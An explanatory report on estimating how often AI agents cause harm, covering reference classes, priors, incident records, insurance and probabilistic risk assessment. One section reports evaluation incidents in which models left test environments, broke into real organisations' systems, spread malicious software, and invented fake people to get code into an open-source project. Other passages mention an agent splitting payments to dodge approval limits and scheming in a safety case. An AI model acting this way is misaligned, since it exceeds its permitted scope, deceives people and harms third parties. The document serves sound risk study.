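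Even for conventional products, the rate depends on what counts as a defect. Freitas-Groff collected rates of serious product defects from sources such as car recalls, drug withdrawals, meat recalls and the American standard for acceptable cancer risk. The rates ranged from about 2 in 10 billion to 58.5%.

The last candidate reference class is the human staff who did the job before. An accounts department can usually look up its duplicate payments, corrected amounts and audit findings. These records cover the firm's own suppliers and use its own definition of a bad payment. They also show how well the alternative works, since the principal is often choosing between the agent and a clerk. If clerks make 4 harmful payments in 100,000, the principal can use that rate as a standard for the agent, even if it is a poor forecast of the agent's own rate.

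The error rate of human clerks may well be a poor forecast of an agent's, because people and models fail for different reasons. A clerk makes more mistakes when tired and may hesitate over a payment that could get them fired. Two copies of a model may well misread the same blurred scan in the same way, which two clerks are unlikely to do. An agent could also repeat an error hundreds of times before anyone intervened, whereas a clerk who handles fifty invoices a day has time to stop after the first complaint.

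### Starting from published priors

A principal with no suitable records might start from a published figure. Delegation Risk Framework's *Probability Priors* offers rough starting distributions for the failure rates of different kinds of components, and these show how much the choice of class matters. The page describes most of them as extrapolations, and Delegation Risk Framework's *Estimates Registry* calls all the framework's estimates "hypotheses to be tested".

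Each prior is a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Beta(*a*, *b*) has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it acts like a record of *a* failures and *b* successes that the analyst has already seen. After *m* failures in *n* new tasks, the average becomes

(*a* + *m*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Suppose a new agent fails at 2 of its first 100 tasks. If we class it as a general language model, with the prior beta(8, 80), its estimated failure rate is (8 + 2)/(88 + 100) = 5.3%. The table shows the estimates for three classes, and how they would change if the agent kept failing at 2% of its tasks. These priors are for accidents; the framework has separate ones for defection.

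| Class | Prior | Average before any tasks | After 2 failures in 100 | After 20 in 1,000 | After 200 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | beta(8, 80) | 9.1% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Agentic | beta(15, 60) | 20% | 9.7% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Deterministic code | beta(1, 10000) | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.19% | 1.0% |

After 100 tasks, the highest estimate is more than 300 times the lowest, although all three analysts have seen the same record. The estimates for the two AI classes converge within a few thousand tasks. The estimate for deterministic code, meaning conventional software that learns nothing from data, changes much more slowly because its prior counts as 10,001 earlier tasks. An analyst who wrongly put the agent in this class would still estimate half the true rate after 10,000 tasks.

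The reasons behind the priors vary in quality. Delegation Risk Framework supports its figure for deterministic code with an industry range of 0.1 to 1 defects per thousand lines, but this can't be converted into a failure rate per run without knowing how often each defect causes a failure. For language models, it cites error rates of 5–20% on reasoning benchmarks, which may be much harder or much easier than the principal's tasks. For agentic systems, it argues that errors compound over many steps, and notes that there is little deployment data. None of the priors measures how many of the failures cause harm.

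The page also suggests multiplying the priors by 2 for financial work and by 4 for very complex tasks. For a very complex financial task, the agentic average of 20% would become 160%, which can't be a probability. The priors are still useful for a sensitivity check. If a principal would make the same decision at 5.3% and at 9.7%, they don't need to decide whether their agent is "agentic" or a "general language model".

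### The dispute over the outside view

In the best-known argument over reference classes for AI, the economist Robin Hanson used past jumps in the rate of growth to predict the next one, which AI might bring about (*Outside View of Singularity*, 2008). He counted four jumps, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Extrapolating from them, he expected the next transition to take a few years at most and to leave the economy doubling every week to month. Early adopters had gained less from each successive jump, so he thought it unlikely that an AI built in somebody's basement would take over the world.

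Hanson defended the method by arguing that errors accumulate quickly when people reason about details, and that people keep reasoning this way even after a warning. They justify it by saying their own case is exceptional, as investors did during the dotcom boom. He told readers to expect similar excuses about AI and to keep "a wary open mind".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that the experiments behind the outside view don't support such a wide use of it. He accepted the experiments themselves. In one, people with detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people without such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In another, Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished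 one day before it, as they remembered doing with similar work in the past.

Yudkowsky compared these cases to drawing balls from a barrel. Someone who has drawn many balls knows a lot about the next one, because the new case is as similar to the past cases as they are to each other, and much the same causes produce them all. Hanson's four jumps are not uniform in this way. Their doubling times fell from 34 million years to 230,000, then to 860, then to about 15, so an extrapolation can draw on only three ratios, each with its own causes.

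Because so little constrains the choice of reference class, people can pick one that suits their conclusion. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". One contributor to the forum LessWrong put the arrival of superhuman AI in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which has a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky could have answered with a class made up of the origin of life and the origin of human design, both of which changed everything that followed. Whatever happened, somebody could later claim that the right class had been obvious. Yudkowsky also objected that someone who says "outside view" may be telling others to stop offering evidence. He thought this reasonable only when the evidence already in hand is strong, as it is with homework.

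In the comments, Hanson denied trying to stop anyone. He had kept debating the subject long after his 2008 post, and he thought that warning people about a weak kind of argument was different from forbidding it. He also described the two views as ends of a continuum, where an outside view uses surface features whose value is widely known and an inside view uses more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He thought the important question was how well grounded the concepts are, and he asked Yudkowsky to say what the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out and to look at how well other people had done using them. Yudkowsky answered that people choose a class to support a conclusion they have already reached, so the label hides the reasoning behind the choice.

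Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less about ordinary cases. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a precise inside view, like an aerospace engineer's, is better than an outside view, which is better than a vague inside view. Hanson said that outside views deserved as much attention as inside views but did not always overrule them. They differed mainly over how useful statistics from past cases are when a new case is unlike them. Yudkowsky thought the statistics stop being useful once the internal causes are different enough, while Hanson thought they become less useful gradually.

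Most delegates fall on the near side of any such edge for some harm modes and beyond it for others. Last month's misread invoices are draws from nearly the same barrel as next month's. The first month in which the agent can change suppliers' bank details is a different matter, and so is any harm that depends on the model pursuing a goal its predecessors didn't have. Yudkowsky's practical suggestion is useful here. He proposed listing the past events with their labels removed, then asking how much they reveal about the new one. "Six thousand invoices from these suppliers, read by last month's version" still sounds informative when listed that way. "Some programs that people called agents" does not. (Some people go further and argue that AI risk has no reference class at all, a claim that a later section takes up.)

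In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the term itself. He listed the things he had heard people call an outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods by intuition, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both his "outside" and "inside" lists. His impression was that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. His main worry was that people gave the other methods credit for experiments that supported only reference classes. He asked people to drop both terms and name the method they were using.

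A critical reviewer of the post replied that people misuse plenty of good words, and that asking what someone means would be enough. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept the terms for a broad contrast between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. Kokotajlo's more specific vocabulary is useful for judging an estimate of harm. He distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which has fewer cases and looser similarities, and from a prior, which may come from intuition alone. By these definitions, the agentic prior of 20% is mainly an intuitive prior, and a comparison between an AI agent and a new employee is an analogy until somebody counts the employees' errors.

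### Weighting several classes together

An analyst can average the estimates from several reference classes instead of choosing one. Freitas-Groff did this for the extinction of humanity by superhuman AI, a far more extreme harm than a bad payment. These are the average estimates for a fifty-year period, with some of the data behind them.

| Reference class | Examples of the data | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
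|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Large animals lost after humans arrived | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | No extinctions so far | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Product defects | Recalled cars, withdrawn drugs | 2.29% | 0.06% |
| AI systems to date | Incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, bioweapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

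Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species class, then to other extinction threats, and far less to the rest. He reduced the weight of estimates that largely repeated one another. The weighted average was 3.75% using the arithmetic mean and about 0.03% using the geometric mean.

Suppose two classes have equal weight, one giving 10% and the other 0.001%. Their arithmetic mean is about 5%, and the low figure hardly affects it. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. (Freitas-Groff averaged odds instead of probabilities, which makes little difference for small numbers.) The arithmetic mean is appropriate if the weights are the probabilities that each class is the right one, because a 50% chance that the risk is 10% makes the overall risk at least 5%. The geometric mean is appropriate if every class gives a noisy estimate of the same quantity and the errors are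 multiples, such as ten times too high or too low. A principal calculating expected harm from several rival classes should normally use the arithmetic mean and expect the class with the highest estimate to dominate the result.

Averaging also leaves a choice of reference class within each row. Half of all large animal species died out after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only relevant case. Freitas-Groff also considered the class of great apes. The other seven species had caused no such extinctions, so dividing the 50% by eight gave 6.25%. For the class of all 450 primate species, the rate was 0.11%.

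The estimate in the row for inventions similarly depends on how one counts them. With no extinctions among *n* inventions and the Jeffreys prior, the estimate is 1/(2 + 2*n*). For the first ten years after an invention, the same history gives 4.5% if one counts ten broad categories of threatening technology and 0.5% if one counts about ninety separate inventions.

Freitas-Groff thought the charge of reference class tennis "informative but not all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others and comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. Here, people who expect catastrophe need to rely on what humans did to other animals. This is a fair defence of using the exercise to see where people disagree, but it gives less support to the averages, because the weights are one person's judgement and no outcomes exist to correct them.

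Once an agent has completed some tasks, its principal can use the outcomes to revise the weights on the reference classes as well as the failure rates. To revise the weights, the principal calculates how probable the observed record was under each class. Under the framework's prior for general language models, exactly 2 failures in 100 tasks had a probability of about 2%. The probability was about 1 in 10,000 under the prior for deterministic code, which assumes that failures are very rare, and about 1 in 19,000 under the agentic prior, which assumes that they are much more common. If the three classes start with equal weight, the language-model class ends with more than 99% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 5.3%.

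That result depends on which classes the analyst thought to include. The framework has a fourth, for narrow machine learning, such as a classifier trained for one task. Its prior is beta(5, 200), which has an average of 2.4%, and under that prior the observed record had a probability of about 22%. Adding this class with equal initial weight would give it more than 90% of the final weight and cut the combined estimate to about 2.6%, even though the agent is plainly not a classifier. A class gains weight when its failure rate roughly fits the observed record, whether or not its members resemble the agent. The weighting can therefore improve an estimate of everyday failures without making the class a better guide to failures that haven't happened yet.

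## What do incident records and insurance show about how often agents do harm?

A base rate of harm is the number of harms divided by the number of tasks. Public incident records include only some of the harms that other firms' agents do, and they almost never include the number of tasks. In the summer of 2026, two organisations that test AI models each published both figures for one kind of misbehaviour, but one organisation's rate was thousands of times higher than the other's.

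### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects press and other reports of harm involving AI, and groups reports of the same event under one incident number. Its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), observed that the incidents with the most reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. It also noted that researchers had difficulty showing whether incidents in a field such as policing were becoming more frequent. A search for "policing" then returned 14 incidents, but calculating a rate would also require data on how often police forces used AI.

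The numerator of a harm rate depends on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. The OECD similarly monitors both AI incidents and "hazards". Near misses are useful for learning what can go wrong, but a principal who counts them as harms will overstate the rate.

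Even a steep rise in recorded incidents doesn't show whether AI causes harm more often per use unless we also know how much use has grown. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). That is an increase of 153% in two years, but if people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2023, incidents per use fell by about 16%. The insurance economist Martin Eling compared four databases of incidents and lawsuits and found annual growth of 29.7% to 62.2%. He warned that these figures partly reflect reporting habits, wider adoption and changes in what the databases cover, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

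Eling also found that in the OECD data, the share of recorded incidents that involved physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. This doesn't show which systems cause physical harm more often per use. Suppose unsupervised systems had 100 incidents in a million uses, 20 of them involving physical harm, and supervised systems had 100 incidents in 100,000 uses, 10 of them involving physical harm. The share would be twice as high for the unsupervised systems, but they would have one-fifth as many physical harm incidents per use.

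Reporting bias can make the count too low or too high. A firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier may correct the mistake and tell nobody. Even if the firm claims on its insurance, the insurer may file the loss under cyber, crime or product liability, and AI's role can be hard to identify, according to a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, as described by IT-Online. However, journalists like stories about AI, so they may report a trivial chatbot error that they would have ignored in ordinary software. A lawsuit may also enter the record before any court has decided whether the harm happened.

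These biases differ between harm modes, so they don't cancel out. If the press reports half of all celebrity deepfakes and one in 10,000 duplicated invoices, ten recorded deepfakes represent 20 actual cases, while one recorded duplicate invoice represents 10,000. A principal therefore can't safely use the records even to rank harm modes by frequency.

### Who appears in the records

*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which firms that deploy AI barely appear so far. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with misinformation dominating the incidents and intellectual property dominating the lawsuits. The typical victims of these harms are people whom a fake impersonates or deceives and authors whose work a developer used for training, rather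 than firms that lose money through their own agents' mistakes.

Its absence has several likely explanations. Copyright suits over training name the company that built the model. The person behind a deepfake is often anonymous. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, classifies the deployer as unknown when a report mentions only "scammers". When a firm's agent overpays an invoice, outsiders may have no reason to sue, and journalists may have no public event to report.

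Timing may also explain some of the absence. Mondaq's *AI Litigation Roundup* says that the first wave of American lawsuits targeted developers, while the current wave increasingly targets the organisations that use their tools. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted more than 700 lawsuits over generative AI in the United States between 2020 and 2025, and concluded that deployers of other companies' tools bear most of the risk. Gallagher Re's total is nearly three times 249, so the two counts must differ in their criteria or the years they cover.

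The definition of a deployer also matters. For an invoice agent, *Whose Risks Count?* would treat the buyer who uses it as the deployer and the billing company that sells it as the provider. If the underlying model failed, its developer would be an upstream provider. But if the billing company leaked its customers' data, it would count as the deployer of that data processing. The study's coders had to work out each party's role from the original articles because the databases define the roles differently.

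The deployers in incident records are not a representative sample. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined cases in the AI Incident Database and found that the deployer was a government body in 37% of those where the developer and deployer were known and different. In *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures by language model applications, reputational damage was the main harm to the deployer in almost 90% of cases, and financial loss in only two cases. Public sources would produce this result even if financial losses were common, because people share screenshots of a chatbot's offensive answers, not of duplicated payments. The records can help a principal think of harm modes, but they are a poor basis for estimating their probabilities.

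### Agents that reached outside systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

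In each incident the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to find a secret hidden on a simulated network. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four runs of one exercise, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, it published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. In the third exercise, the model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

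Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the search, these events would probably never have entered an incident database.

The search was itself incomplete. Anthropic later found that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case of similar or worse severity. It also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, partly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. (What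 the incidents did to Anthropic's own risk ratings is a matter for a later section.)

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that week. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff found that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour, reviewed all of them, and found no resulting real-world harm.

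### Explaining the gap between the two rates

Anthropic and AISI both published the number of runs they had reviewed, which makes these cases more informative than most database entries. In both, a run was one attempt by an AI agent at a cybersecurity exercise. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| | Anthropic, July review | AISI |
|---|---|---|
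| Runs reviewed | 141,006 | 122 |
| Models | Claude models | Seven models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in some runs | Open on purpose in all runs |
| What counted | Breaking into a real organisation's systems | Any action outside the test's scope, successful or not |
| Result | 3 incidents, in 6 runs | 19 actions, in 10 runs |
| Share of runs | 1 in 23,501 | 1 in 12 |

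Measured per run, AISI's rate of 8.2% is about 1,900 times Anthropic's. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, because four of the runs were attacks on the same company and count as one incident. Using Anthropic's rate of one incident per 47,002 runs makes the gap nearly 4,000-fold, but that compares Anthropic's incidents with AISI's runs.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in opportunity. AISI gave every agent an internet connection. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which it thought Claude could have obtained one, and it didn't report in July how many did. If 1% did, for example, the rate among connected runs would be 6 in 1,410, or 0.4%, and the gap would shrink to about 19-fold. Anthropic later recreated a similar exercise in simulation, with no solution inside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts.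 A model's rate of harmful behaviour can therefore be tiny across all tests even if it is very high in the situation that triggers the behaviour.

The two organisations also counted different things. AISI's 19 actions include failed attempts, which Anthropic's July total leaves out. If AISI had counted only runs that led to real-world harm, it would have found 0 in 122. By the rule of three, that is compatible with any rate up to about 2.5%, including Anthropic's.

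AISI's overall rate of 8% also depended on the mix of models it tested. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 combined. Faults in some of AISI's tasks also led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules, though agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

The runs within each set were not independent of one another. One of AISI's agents left public messages that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than as four independent failures. A principal could reasonably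 count the four incidents as one configuration problem with several consequences, which leaves very little data for estimating a rate.

After Anthropic's wider search, the count was seven runs in 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. That rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, even though the number of known cases went up, because most of the transcripts in the larger total gave the model no comparable chance to do this kind of harm. The total includes training records, tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs from subagents, so one run may account for several transcripts.

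None of these figures is a base rate for an agent that pays invoices, because the models had instructions to break into computers and both organisations had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, while AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. For a principal, the incidents are better evidence that agents can cause harm in this way than of how often they do. They are also a reason to check which outside systems an agent can reach, instead of relying on what the agent has been told.

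### How insurers price agents without a claims history

Insurers lose money if they underestimate the probability of harm. They usually estimate the expected cost of claims from past claims, then add a margin, called a loading, for expenses, profit and the risk of a bad year. But there are few past claims involving AI agents. Allianz expects the AI-related cases it is tracking to cost the industry roughly $100 million in total, too little to put AI among commercial insurers' top 20 causes of loss. Its examples are allegedly defective safety systems in vehicles and shareholders' suits over misleading statements about AI, so they provide little evidence about agents that act for a principal.

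One substitute is to score what an agent does. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing insurance from traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's actions. It uses cyber, software and AI incident records to estimate how much a failure costs, but treats none of them as direct evidence of how often agents cause claims. In its simulations, the risk score *R* of a session is a weighted average of two figures, the mean risk of all the actions and the mean risk of the worst ones. The estimated probability of failure is then

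1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6*R*))

A score of 0.5 gives 50%, and even a score of zero gives 4.7%. The formula may help an insurer compare sessions or stress-test its finances, but its output is not an observed frequency of harm.

Insurers often rely on simulated tests of how likely a system is to make errors, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Their estimate is largely an inside view, though one they have staked money on. If a principal has already seen the developer's test results and the insurer used similar tests, the premium adds little new evidence about the agent.

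Insurers can also cap payouts to limit their losses if they misjudge a risk. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. An underwriter who can't tell whether the yearly chance of a loss that size is 0.1% or 1% faces an expected cost between $50,000 and $500,000. That is a wide range, but without a limit the size of the loss would be uncertain too. Buyers can also use the limit and the price to infer an upper bound on the insurer's estimate of the risk. If an insurer charges $20,000 for $1 million of cover and expects at least to break even, it must put the chance of a total loss at no more than 2%.

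That inference fails if the policy doesn't cover what the agent will do. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that some AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain. The first kind may well not cover an agent whose developer updates the model every month, and the exclusion in the second could apply to almost any agent built on a large language model.

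Many insurers have chosen to exclude AI from coverage instead of pricing the risk. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria for insurability and was under strain on five more. An exclusion suggests that the insurer doesn't trust its estimate of the risk or doesn't want the exposure, so an insurer could exclude even an agent that rarely does harm.

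Older insurance policies that neither mention nor exclude AI may still cover harm it causes, which insurers call silent cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that insures AI agents, says that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is of this kind and that it is largely unpriced, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Some people in the industry think such warnings are exaggerated to sell new products. Either way, a premium set before the insured firm had an agent doesn't include an estimate of the agent's risk.

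*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that many underwriters also misjudge how well their customers manage AI risk. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. This is weak evidence, because the surveys covered different groups and "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature".

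Insurers also worry about many losses happening at once, a risk that a single principal can mostly ignore. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from an agent. Claims will average $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, most years will be fairly close to that average. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, 99 years in 100 will have no claims and the other will cost $1 billion. For this reason, Eling recommends narrow cover, low limits and prices based on scenarios.

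### Simulating a misjudged failure rate

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents and compensating their users, and simulates what happens to an insurer that gets the failure rate wrong. Under the standard, a third party holds the agent's fee until the work passes a check. If the agent must handle the user's money before anyone can check the result, the user can buy insurance from an underwriter, who may require a deposit from the agent's provider. If the agent fails, the provider forfeits any deposit and the underwriter pays the rest of the loss.

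The simulation consists of 5,000 jobs, with an average failure rate of 15%. The underwriter estimates each job's failure probability *p* with two kinds of error, a false-negative rate *fn* for risk it misses and a false-positive rate *fp* for risk it imagines:

estimate = *p*(1 − *fn*) + (1 − *p*)*fp*

If an underwriter misses half of the true risk and has no false positives, it estimates a 15% chance of failure as 7.5%. Adding a false-positive rate of 10% raises the estimate to 16%, but this is close to the true risk only because the two errors nearly cancel for that job. With the same error rates, the underwriter estimates a 1% risk as 10.4% and a 40% risk as 26%, so careful providers pay too much for insurance and dangerous ones pay too little.

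When the underwriter missed all of the true risk and added no false risk, it charged nothing and finished with a balance of −67,483. Users accepted cover on 82% of jobs, up from 45% when the estimates were perfect, and their losses fell by up to 91% at the underwriter's expense. Cheap and popular cover therefore does not show that an agent is safe, and in a real market it would protect users only until the underwriter ran out of money.

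Even with perfect estimates, the underwriter finished with a balance of −1,412 when it charged no loading (a markup over the expected payout). Hua and colleagues conclude that it needs a loading to survive. Real insurers do need one, but this result is weak evidence for that. Under the paper's rules, the premium without a loading exactly equals the expected payout, so the expected balance is zero, and a few unusually large failures could easily produce a loss of this size. A loading of 10% raised the balance to 3,419. A loading of 100%, which doubled the premium, cut the share of jobs insured to 13%.

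Hua and colleagues did not calibrate the simulation to real failure rates, and 15% is far above what a principal would accept from an invoice agent. False alarms matter much more when failures are rare. If an agent does harm once in 100,000 payments, a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises the underwriter's estimate to about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high.

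## How does direct analysis turn a system's details into a probability?

A principal with no good record of comparable agents can still study how the new agent and its controls work. Engineers' standard method for this is probabilistic risk assessment. They split an accident into steps, give each step a probability and combine the results. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power and chemical plants, where the worst accidents are too rare for past counts to give a reliable probability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) adapts it to general-purpose AI systems.

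### From a list of hazards to a number

The assessment starts with a list of hazards. To build it, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to consider what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of the world it can affect. The assessors imagine each item at its highest plausible level, hold everything else constant and ask which harms become possible. They look for harm from competence as well as incompetence. For example, an invoice agent could fail at its task by misreading an amount, but it could also complete the task in a way the principal didn't want, by splitting a large payment into five small ones to stay under an approval limit. A list of possible errors would probably leave out the second case.

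Assessors then connect each hazard to a harm. They draw an event tree by starting from an initial event and working forwards, adding a branch wherever more than one outcome is possible. They draw a fault tree by starting from the harm and working backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using both, since each can reveal paths that the other misses.

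In an invented example, an agent misreads the payment instruction on 1 invoice in 100. A check misses 1 in 20 of those errors, and 1 in 10 of the wrong payments that go out cannot be reversed. These figures are worse than those in the earlier invoice example. The event tree has four endings.

| Ending | Probability | Per 100,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the invoice correctly | 0.99 | 99,000 |
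| The agent misreads it and the check catches the error | 0.01 × 0.95 | 950 |
| A wrong payment goes out and the firm recovers the money | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 45 |
| A wrong payment goes out and the firm loses the money | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 5 |

Multiplying the probabilities along the last path gives 1 in 20,000. At 200 invoices a day, the firm would lose money this way three or four times a year.

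Other hazards need their own trees, and the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the harmful endings. If 1 invoice in 10,000 is a convincing fake, the check passes half of the fakes, and the firm fails to recover half of the money it sends, fraud adds another 1 in 40,000. The total is then about 1 in 13,000. If one payment could fall on both paths, the sum counts it twice and is slightly too high. Leaving a harmful path off both trees makes the sum too low.

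Every probability after the first is conditional on the steps before it. Wisakanto and colleagues write a simple misuse scenario in the same way:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

For the invoice agent, the 1 in 10 must be the share of wrong payments missed by the check that are irreversible, which may differ from the share among all payments. If the check mostly misses errors on foreign transfers, and half of those transfers are irreversible, the firm will lose money on 1 invoice in 4,000.

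### Bands instead of exact figures

A firm can measure how often its agent misreads an invoice, but no such data exist for many AI hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors place each likelihood in a tenfold band, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and record the evidence and assumptions behind it. They consider a defensible order of magnitude more useful than an unsupported precise figure.

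Their scales are for harm to society, and the lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million of damage, far above an $8,400 invoice payment. The likelihoods also apply to a whole assessment period, such as a year. An agent that handles 73,000 invoices in a year, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of a loss on each, is about 97% likely to cause at least one loss, which moves the hazard from the band just described to the highest one. A principal can borrow the method but needs a severity scale that suits their own losses.

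Wisakanto and colleagues also combine scenarios differently. Their report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios, so that mild ones don't dilute a serious one. This can understate the total risk, because ten separate paths of 1 in 20,000 add up to 1 in 2,000, while the highest single path is still 1 in 20,000. The method also tends to overstate the risk of each path, because it keeps the highest estimate when assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons. A principal can use the report card to help decide which hazard to tackle first, but can't take probabilities from it to calculate expected cost.

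### When the checker shares the agent's blind spots

As in the earlier invoice example, the estimate is too low if the check shares the agent's weaknesses. If a checker that runs on the same model misses half of the agent's errors instead of 1 in 20, the firm loses money on 1 invoice in 2,000, ten times the first estimate.

Even a small overlap increases losses. If the checker can never catch 10% of the agent's errors and misses 1 in 20 of the rest, it misses 14.5% overall, and the firm loses money on about 1 invoice in 6,900. Most of those losses come from the 10% it can never catch.

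Adding a second checker helps little if it misses the same errors as the first. If the principal assumes that the second checker also misses 1 in 20 errors, independently of the first, the estimate falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 400,000. But if there are about 47% of errors that neither checker can detect, so that the first misses half of all errors, the second only improves the true rate from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 2,100. The principal would then believe that the system was nearly 200 times safer than it is.

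An analyst can test for this problem by running both checkers on errors the agent has made and measuring how often both miss the same error. Multiplying their separate miss rates is justified only if the product is close to that measured rate. An unrelated safeguard, such as a fixed payment limit or a phone call to the supplier, is less likely to miss the errors that the agent misses.

### Working down from a target

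An analyst using an event tree starts with the details and works up to a total probability. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its developers can instead start with the total, by choosing the highest probability of harm they will accept. They divide that probability among the ways the harm could happen, then try to show that the probability of each is no higher than its share.

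*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft of an illustrative case for RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its robots' software. The main claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 probability of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, at any point in the life of the products that contain the agent's code.

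| Source of unacceptable harm | Allowance | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 1 in 10,000 | No derivation of the figure |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Divided into mistakes and scheming |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Divided by pathway, shares not set |
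| Scheming through the robots' code | 1 in 40,000 | Outlined, with most evidence still to gather |
| Scheming through RobotCorp's own systems | Not set | Outlined only |

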